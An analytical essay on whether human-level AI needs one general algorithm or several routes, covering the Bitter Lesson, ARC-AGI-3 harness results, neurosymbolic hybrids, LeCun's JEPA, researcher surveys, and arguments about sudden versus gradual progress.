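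The best-known argument for general methods is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton observes that AI researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually did much better. In chess, programs that relied on deep search beat those built on human knowledge of the game. Programs that learned from self-play later did the same in Go. The same happened in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton argues that this is because computing keeps getting cheaper, while human knowledge has to be added by hand.

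Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" favours two general methods, search and learning, without choosing between them. The systems that beat people at Go used both. The lesson also allows for built-in structure. Convolution and attention are both human designs, and they helped because they made better use of computing power.

The ARC contests provide newer examples. The mid-2026 leader on ARC-AGI-3 was an open language model that plays by writing and running Python (ARC Prize, 2026). Its developers at Tufa Labs found that hand-crafted tools made it worse, and that most of their gains came from better underlying models and from showing it pictures of the board. The third-placed entrant had written software to generate several possible moves and choose between them, but got his best score with it switched off. Nguyen and Trinh built 95,993 artificial puzzles from 12,000 carefully chosen rules. Training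 on these didn't improve their small puzzle-solving model, but training on 1,920 real puzzles did.

Built-in structure can also greatly improve a language model's performance. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, software that has a language model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. With two Claude models, Schema scored 99 per cent on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13 per cent on the same games without Schema and 95 per cent with it. Schema replayed games that went badly, sometimes with a stronger model, and kept the better score, but that can't explain most of such a large difference.

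A few weeks later GPT-6 Astra was writing its own rules for the games without Schema. One would expect this from Sutton's essay. Schema's designers had found a good way to think about the games, and a stronger model then used a similar one.

Sutton disagrees with the many people who see the success of language models as a triumph of the Bitter Lesson. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. He said they have no goal in the outside world by which to judge an action right or wrong, and they don't go on learning from the results of what they do. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, because experience, unlike human writing, is unlimited. That would make the reliance on human text another example of the Bitter Lesson.

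Part of this criticism is weaker now. Reinforcement learning gives a language model a definite goal, such as producing a proof that Lean accepts, and Astra discovered the rules of games by playing them. But Astra stored its discoveries in notes rather than in its weights, so it has to reread the notes to use what it learned. Sutton's point about continual learning therefore still applies to systems of this kind.

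### Marcus and the hybrids already in use

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who also doubts that the cortex runs on one algorithm, has argued for decades that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic systems. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he claims that the industry has quietly accepted this. Leading chatbots now write Python programs and run them on an interpreter, a classic symbolic system that follows exact rules. Coding agents also combine the two, with an ordinary program that runs the model in a loop, carries out its commands and reports any errors.

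Marcus is right that these products are composite systems, and the tools do help. The company xAI reported that its model Grok 4 answered about 25 per cent of a set of very hard academic questions without tools and about 39 per cent with them. But the tools included web search as well as Python, and looking something up is not symbolic reasoning, so the figures don't show how much the symbolic part contributed.

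The same problem affects comparisons on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, scored 70.3 per cent with the standard software and 100 per cent when the software kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8 and 97.5 per cent respectively. The software around a model can evidently matter as much as the choice of model. But in these cases it only gave the model a better memory, and the neural network still did the reasoning.

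Marcus earlier claimed that networks couldn't reason reliably about abstract rules without built-in machinery for symbols. Astra's shorthand counts against that, because the network learned to write and use the symbols itself. The weaker claim, that a network works better with exact tools, is now hard to dispute.

### General ability from many systems

General ability might also come from many cooperating systems, none of which is general. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed that AI would develop as a growing collection of services, each with a limited task. One service might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others might develop new services as needed. Together, the services could eventually do any intellectual work, although none of them would be an agent with a mind like a person's.

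Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind revived the idea, which they call "patchwork AGI", in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). Part of their argument is that a company with a million invoices to process won't pay for the most capable model if a small one will do. Cheap specialised agents could then trade with one another, some dividing up large jobs and finding others to do the pieces. General ability might first appear in the whole network, without any laboratory having built it on purpose. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) similarly think it is better to ask which combination of models, tools, institutions and incentives could produce general intelligence than to ask which model is the smartest.

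OpenCog's methods all work on one shared store, whereas the agents in Tomašev's network could belong to different owners and exchange ordinary messages. It would therefore be easier to add a part that works by an entirely new method to Tomašev's network, but harder for its parts to share half-finished work.

One objection is that mistakes accumulate. If a job passes through ten agents and each does its part correctly 95 per cent of the time, the job succeeds only 60 per cent of the time, unless something catches the errors. Developments since 2019 have also gone partly against Drexler. The most useful services now come from a few general models, and a team of AI agents often consists of copies of one model with different instructions. Specialists may still be cheaper for routine work, as Tomašev and colleagues expect, but the general models came first.

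### The hardware lottery

Transformers trained by gradient descent dominate AI, but this is imperfect evidence that they are the best method. *The Hardware Lottery* (Sara Hooker, 2020) argues that an idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks are its main example. Researchers had worked out the essential methods for training deep networks by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow at the calculations. Then people started using graphics chips made for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could detect cats. A year later, another team did similar work with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

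The transformer was also lucky to suit the available hardware, because it makes full use of graphics chips and the LSTM can't. AlexNot's search, by contrast, makes many small decisions that depend on earlier ones, so it runs on an ordinary processor and gains little from the chips the industry spends most of its money on.

Money and talent reinforce the advantage. Suppose two approaches are equally promising, but 99 research teams work on one and a single team on the other. If each team has a 1 per cent chance of a breakthrough every year, the popular approach will produce about one a year and the other about one a century. An outsider who compared their records would wrongly conclude that the popular approach was far better. Chip designers then build their next products for the popular approach, which makes it even harder for the other to catch up.

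Training different architectures with equal compute removes only some of this bias. Equal numbers of arithmetic operations can take very different amounts of time on the same chip, and the popular architecture benefits from tricks developed over years.

A method's success still matters despite the lottery, because anyone who wants human-level AI soon has to build it with existing chips, and a method that suits those chips is better for that purpose. But such a head start, like the airplane's over the helicopter, doesn't show that other methods can't work.

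### Rival bets

Yann LeCun has made the most prominent bet against language models. He thinks that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that an intelligent system needs a world model to predict the results of its actions. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and started Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026.

LeCun doesn't want the system to predict every detail. Nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move, and a network that tries to will waste most of its effort. His joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts a representation of what will happen instead of a picture of it. If E is the network that turns a picture into a representation and P is the predictor, training reduces the distance

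‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖

where x is the present scene, a is an action and y is the scene that follows. The network could cheat by giving every scene the same representation, which would make the distance zero, so the training method has to prevent this.

The best-known result is V-JEPA 2, which Assran and colleagues at Meta published in 2025. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms. To move an object, the system predicts the results of many possible movements and chooses those that should bring the scene closest to a picture of the goal. In laboratories that were not in its training data, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of trials, and did the same with a box in 65 per cent. It took about 16 seconds to plan each action, whereas a model that generated video took about four minutes.

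This is a good result from so little robot data. But the tasks were short, and the researchers had to supply pictures of the intermediate stages as well as the final goal. This approach has not yet produced anything comparable to a language model's range of intellectual work. It may matter most for physical tasks, since robots built with other methods still struggle with them.

LeCun's approach is also less radical than his criticism of language models suggests. V-JEPA 2 is a transformer and learns by gradient descent. He changes the kind of data and what the network has to predict. If his approach reached human-level AI before language models did, it would show that predicting text is not the only route, but it would also be consistent with the view that gradient descent is the one essential algorithm.

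David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which is pursuing reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton had argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI would soon learn mainly from its own actions instead of human data. Chollet and Knoop's company, Ndea, is combining deep learning with program synthesis, as they recommended for ARC. Such a system would learn partly by assembling short programs, so this approach departs furthest of the three from gradient descent.

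## Expert opinion and what the answer implies for forecasts

Surveys of AI researchers usually cover when human-level AI will arrive, but seldom how. The best-known surveys that did cover how all predate the gold-medal scores that language models reached at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and the mathematical results of 2026.

### What surveys have asked about routes

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report a survey they ran between November 2012 and May 2013. They described a machine that could do most jobs as well as an ordinary person and asked which research approaches might contribute the most to developing one. Respondents could choose as many of the 17 answers as they liked.

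Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to take part in their survey, and 170 replied. About two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted on the theory of AI or on general intelligence. Only 29 came from people on a list of the 100 most-cited authors in AI.

| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
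| Cognitive architectures that integrate several abilities | 42.0% |
| Algorithms that neuroscientists find in the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| AI with a body | 34.9% |
| Methods nobody has thought of yet | 32.5% |
| Emulation of a whole brain | 29.0% |
| Simulated evolution | 29.0% |
| Logic | 21.3% |
| Nothing will ever help | 17.8% |

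Respondents chose cognitive science most often, although it has had little direct influence on language models. Neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets are the main ingredients of today's AI, but each was chosen by fewer than 40 per cent of respondents.

The shares for all 17 answers add up to 473 per cent, so the average respondent chose between four and five. This doesn't show that respondents held the multiple-routes view, because the question was about what would *contribute*. Someone who chose neural networks, hardware and datasets may have had in mind a single system that combined them.

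Müller and Bostrom didn't attach much significance to the particular options. They included the question partly to make people think about what was involved before giving dates, and they found no relevant link between the approaches people chose and the dates they predicted. The choice of sample can matter a lot, since whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software) got 46 per cent among people from the general-intelligence conferences and zero among the most-cited authors.

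The most quoted figure today comes from a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), a panel of 24 researchers worked on the report from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and surveyed 475 people, 67 per cent of them academics. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* gives the main result, that 76 per cent thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The question covered all current approaches, not only the language models named in The Decoder's headline.

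The 76 per cent is probably a share of only those among the 475 respondents who answered the questions on AGI, because respondents chose which of the report's 17 themes to answer questions on. AAAI (2025) warns of the resulting bias in its chapter on embodied AI, which only 31 per cent of respondents chose; 36 per cent chose *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If about a third answered the questions on AGI, the 76 per cent amounts to about 120 people.

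It is also hard to tell what those people meant. A researcher who thought that language models needed only a better memory could have given the same answer as one who thought neural networks were a dead end. "Current approaches" have also changed since then. At the time, laboratories had only recently begun using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason, and a respondent could reasonably have counted later improvements to that method as something new.

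Over 60 per cent of respondents said that a system approaching human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic. There is no agreed way to measure how symbolic a system is. When a language model writes a proof in Lean, for example, the proof is in a symbolic language and a symbolic program checks every line, but a neural network finds the argument. One could call that system almost entirely symbolic or hardly symbolic.

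Of those who answered the questions on embodied AI, 75 per cent agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research, but only 35 per cent thought artificial evolution was a promising way to achieve it. The chapter is fairly optimistic, and suggests that researchers may already have "some (or most?) of the building blocks" for a machine that acts in the world as capably as a person.

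AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents results from a larger survey in 2024, the latest in a series that began in 2016. The series concentrates on when AI will reach human level, how fast progress will be and how good or bad the consequences will be, so it doesn't help much with routes. To find out how far the results of 2026 have changed minds about routes, someone would have to ask researchers AAAI's question again, preferably with separate answers for small improvements and new principles.

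### How many ideas are missing

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks hardly any new ideas are necessary. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he stood by a view he had written down in 2017, that clever techniques matter little compared with a few basic ingredients, including computing power, the quantity and quality of data, and a training objective that still works at a very large scale.

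Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in December 2025 that scaling might be enough, but that he suspected one or two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer or AlphaGo would be needed. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that AI was leaving an age of scaling and returning to an age of research. His main concern was that models generalise much worse than people.

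*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, sorts such opinions into two camps. One thinks scaling is enough, with "incremental architectural improvements along the way". The other expects current methods to fall short, but some of its members think targeted innovations, such as LeCun's predictive architecture or a better combination of neural networks with symbolic reasoning, will close the gap. The moderate members of the two camps hardly disagree, since the same change could be called an incremental improvement or a targeted innovation.

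The review also describes a more pessimistic possibility, that current systems can neither reach human level nor invent the architecture that would. The new theorems of 2026 make this less plausible, because they show that language models can find ideas that people had missed for decades. But a proof checker can quickly verify a proof, while testing a new architecture may take months and a lot of computing power.

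Scaling laws have predicted from the start that enlarging a model brings diminishing returns. With an exponent of 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute lowers the reducible loss by about 11 per cent, whether the model is small or large. Returns that diminish at the predicted rate are therefore no sign that the method has reached a limit, although diminishing returns are a common reason for thinking that something is missing. *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026), for example, cites them to argue that researchers should turn from enlarging a single model to building systems of several agents.

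Asking which abilities are missing is more informative than asking how many ideas are missing. The Decoder lists the shortcomings the AAAI panel saw in early 2025: long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events, causal reasoning and a grasp of physical reality. Models have since become much better at long tasks, and software that saves their notes partly makes up for the lack of memory. Continual learning and physical skill remain weak. According to Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence*, a summary of a panel discussion at Davos, the AI researcher Yejin Choi is working on continual learning and on test-time training, in which a model keeps adjusting its weights while in use.

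In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, say the likely form of a human-level system is "more concrete than ever (but not certain)". They think progress may continue without major obstacles until at least 2030, but consider it equally possible that current methods will reach their limits by then.

### Whether more routes make success likelier

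People who think many routes could lead to human-level AI often conclude that it is more likely to arrive soon, because only one route has to work. How much having many routes raises that likelihood depends on what the routes have in common.

Suppose there are five routes and each has a 20 per cent chance of working by a certain date. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

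1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

Now suppose that none of them can work without the same new advance, which has a chance s of arriving in time. If each route still has a 20 per cent chance overall, its chance once the advance exists must be 0.2/s. The chance that at least one works is then

s × [1 − (1 − 0.2/s)⁵]

| Chance of the shared advance | Chance of each route once it exists | Chance that at least one works | Chance of a second route if the first fails |
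|---|---|---|---|
| No shared advance needed | 20% | 67% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% | 46% | 15% |
| 25% | 80% | 25% | 5% |

Each route looks equally promising in all three cases, so a forecaster who considers the routes one at a time won't notice how the cases differ. In the last case, five routes are only slightly better than one, and adding a hundred more would barely help.

The last column matters for judging the record of past projects. If the routes are independent, one project's failure shouldn't change our estimate of the others' chances, but if they all depend on an unlikely advance, it suggests that the advance hasn't happened and that the others are much less likely to work. Once the advance has happened, though, the chance that at least one of the five works rises to 92 per cent in the second case and to more than 99.9 per cent in the third.

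Under the unifying-principle view, all routes to human-level AI must conform to the same principle, but this delays them only if people have to *understand* the principle before they can build anything that works. The Wrights flew without a theory of stability, whereas the people who built space rockets relied on theory from the beginning. If AI is like the airplane, several teams could succeed or fail fairly independently even though all their designs obey one principle. If it is like spaceflight, every team depends on someone discovering the principle, and the lower figures apply.

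AI has so far been more like the airplane, in that engineers have built very capable systems without an agreed theory. Still, the most prominent routes to human-level AI aren't independent. LeCun's programme and the language models he criticises both learn by gradient descent on large numbers of chips, so a limit to what gradient descent can learn, or a long chip shortage, would hold back both.

A forecaster can also overestimate the chance of success by counting variants as separate routes. Five designs may look different before anyone has succeeded, but those that work may all turn out to be versions of one method.

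Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from human-level AI to systems more capable than large organisations of people: further scaling, new paradigms, large groups of agents, and AI that improves itself. They note that several could happen at once, and consider how each possible obstacle would affect each pathway. Analysing the routes to human-level AI in the same way would improve forecasts, because it would show which routes are likely to fail together.

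### The one-algorithm argument for a sudden jump

The number of ideas still missing also affects how suddenly human-level AI might arrive. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes an argument for an abrupt jump. If a technology is simple, people may discover it in very few steps, perhaps only one. If it is also valuable, each step will bring a huge improvement. So if intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, AI might become far more capable as soon as somebody finds it.

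The page gives three reasons for suspecting that intelligence is simple. Intelligence seems to have evolved fairly quickly. The mental skills needed to play Go may be enough for many other kinds of thinking. And deep learning may already be the algorithm and need only more hardware and some adjustment.

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. Chess programs, for instance, made a little over five years' progress at once in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years seem to be rare in technology. AI Impacts had verified about five at the time of writing and knew of several other likely cases. It argues that people have invented many simple things, so if simplicity usually led to jumps, there should have been more of them. Anyone who thinks intelligence is much simpler than all those inventions needs a strong reason.

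This is a reasonable starting point, but we can't calculate a rate from five cases without knowing how many technologies the researchers examined. Their search was also unfinished, and by 2020 the same project knew of ten events that had each brought more than a century's progress at once on some measure. One was the atomic bomb, which was thousands of times more powerful for its weight than earlier explosives. Such jumps still look uncommon, but they can happen in very important technologies.

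AI Impacts deliberately leaves out jumps from zero, such as the first airplane, because an invention can be completely new and still improve very little that people care about. The Wrights' airplane was 40 feet wide, but it could not fly far, fast or high, and for many years a train was a much better way to travel. The arrival of human-level AI would be abrupt in a more important sense only if the best systems just before it were far less useful.

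### A few large insights or many small ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, and Robin Hanson, an economist, debated this question on a blog in 2008. According to *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a core part of their disagreement was whether human-level AI needs a few large insights or many small ones. If a few are enough, a small team might find the last one and pull far ahead. If it takes thousands, many teams will find them and copy one another, so no team is likely to get far ahead.

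Yudkowsky argues from human evolution. People and chimpanzees separated recently by evolutionary standards, but only people do science, so a small number of changes to the brain may have made an enormous difference. Hanson replied that, according to a large body of research, nearly all innovation consists of small gains. He later suggested collecting data on many software projects to test whether progress in AI comes in larger lumps than progress in other software.

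AI Impacts also questions the comparison with chimpanzees. Our ancestors may have been bad at science only because evolution was not selecting for it. And people succeed partly because language lets them share discoveries, so a person living in isolation would not invent much.

Recent measurements are mixed on whether AI progress comes from many small improvements or a few large insights. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, and attribute this largely to many incremental changes. Gundlach and colleagues, however, traced most of the progress they could explain in language models to one large insight, the change from LSTMs to transformers, although their estimate extrapolates from very small models.

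The transformer may have been a very large insight, but its advantage over the LSTM grew with the compute budget, so laboratories got most of the benefit gradually, as they bought more computing power. So Yudkowsky could be right that a few insights matter most, and Hanson could also be right that capabilities grow gradually.

Yudkowsky had not always emphasised simplicity. He wrote in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) that intelligence is the expression of "a complex set of principles". He blamed many of AI's failures on researchers' "physics envy", the hope that one simple process would explain every mental ability. He described the mind as a system of specialised parts on five levels, from computer code and the senses up to concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

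Someone who rejects the single-algorithm view can still expect a sudden jump, because a design with many parts could also lead to one. Yudkowsky compared the parts of a mind to organs, and noted that a person without a heart is dead, not just less efficient. If a mind's parts depend on one another that much, a machine that lacks only one of them might do almost nothing, and adding the missing part would greatly improve it at once.

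Language models haven't developed that way. They were useful while they still lacked several important human abilities, and they improved as developers added some of them. They also became very general with a fairly uniform design, which Yudkowsky's paper gave little reason to expect. He could answer that training builds the specialised parts inside the network, so the complexity is still there even though no engineer designed it.

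*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, puts more weight on general methods. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play only chess, whereas the algorithms behind AlphaGo could master chess and Atari games as well as Go. The supplement concludes that some methods are much more general than others, but says that nobody has a mature theory of generality.

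### How intelligible intelligence is

Salamon and colleagues argued in 2010 that many disagreements about the future of AI come down to the "intelligibility of intelligence". By this they meant how far efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple principles, as in physics, instead of being a collection of special tricks. The more intelligible intelligence is, the more they expected human-level AI to come from a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning, and to improve rapidly afterwards. Such an AI might also be transparent enough for people to show that it was safe. If intelligence is unintelligible, they expected gradual progress and systems that nobody fully understands.

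Some of their evidence comes from brain size, which correlates with intelligence among people, among rats and across species. This suggests that evolution can increase intelligence by adding more of what is already there. If intelligence were only a collection of tricks, a larger brain would need many new tricks to be of any use. They compare this to a phone book, where no simple change to the first half will produce the numbers in the second. They also cite the separate evolution of complex learning in several groups of animals.

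Other evidence is mixed. Human societies became more capable through general ideas, such as the scientific method and markets, but also through specific ones, such as potato farming and plastics. AI has likewise advanced through both general methods, such as networks of probabilities, and special ones, such as Google's method of ranking web pages. Salamon and colleagues concluded that the evidence weakly favoured intelligibility, and therefore a relatively abrupt rise in AI's abilities.

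Deep learning has since separated features they expected to occur together. Its learning procedure is short and general, as the intelligible view predicts. But the networks it produces are hard to understand, and much of their progress has come from gradually adding hardware, as the unintelligible view predicts. Their argument from brain size now looks more like an argument for scale, since one can enlarge a brain or a network without understanding how it works. A simple algorithm therefore doesn't guarantee that AI will arrive suddenly or be easy to understand.

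### If the algorithm is already known

The one-algorithm argument predicts a jump only if nobody has found the algorithm yet. AI Impacts points out that if researchers already have it, they probably just need to accumulate enough hardware, which people would ordinarily expect to produce steady progress. The success of language models has since made it much more plausible that researchers already have the algorithm.

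Genewein and colleagues estimate how fast such progress might be. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms make the same computing power worth about 3 times as much:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11

They round this down to a tenfold increase in "effective compute" each year. This growth is extremely fast but fairly steady, so forecasters can extrapolate it. However, the individual factors are uncertain, and spending can't grow at that rate forever.

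Steady progress can look sudden on a particular task. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will almost never succeed. At 99.9 per cent it will succeed 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.99 per cent it will succeed 90 per cent of the time. Someone who measured only finished tasks would see a jump that they could have predicted from the rate of mistakes per step.

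Progress could also become sudden without a great insight, if AI systems speed up the research that improves them. Suppose the first doubling of their abilities takes a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the previous one. Mathematically, there would be infinitely many doublings within two years. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth, and expect that in any real system some obstacle would slow it long before then. AI Impacts adds that feedback loops are common and very rarely go far enough to dominate the world. But such acceleration is possible even if Hanson is right that progress consists of many small insights, because a large number of AI systems doing research could find small insights very quickly.
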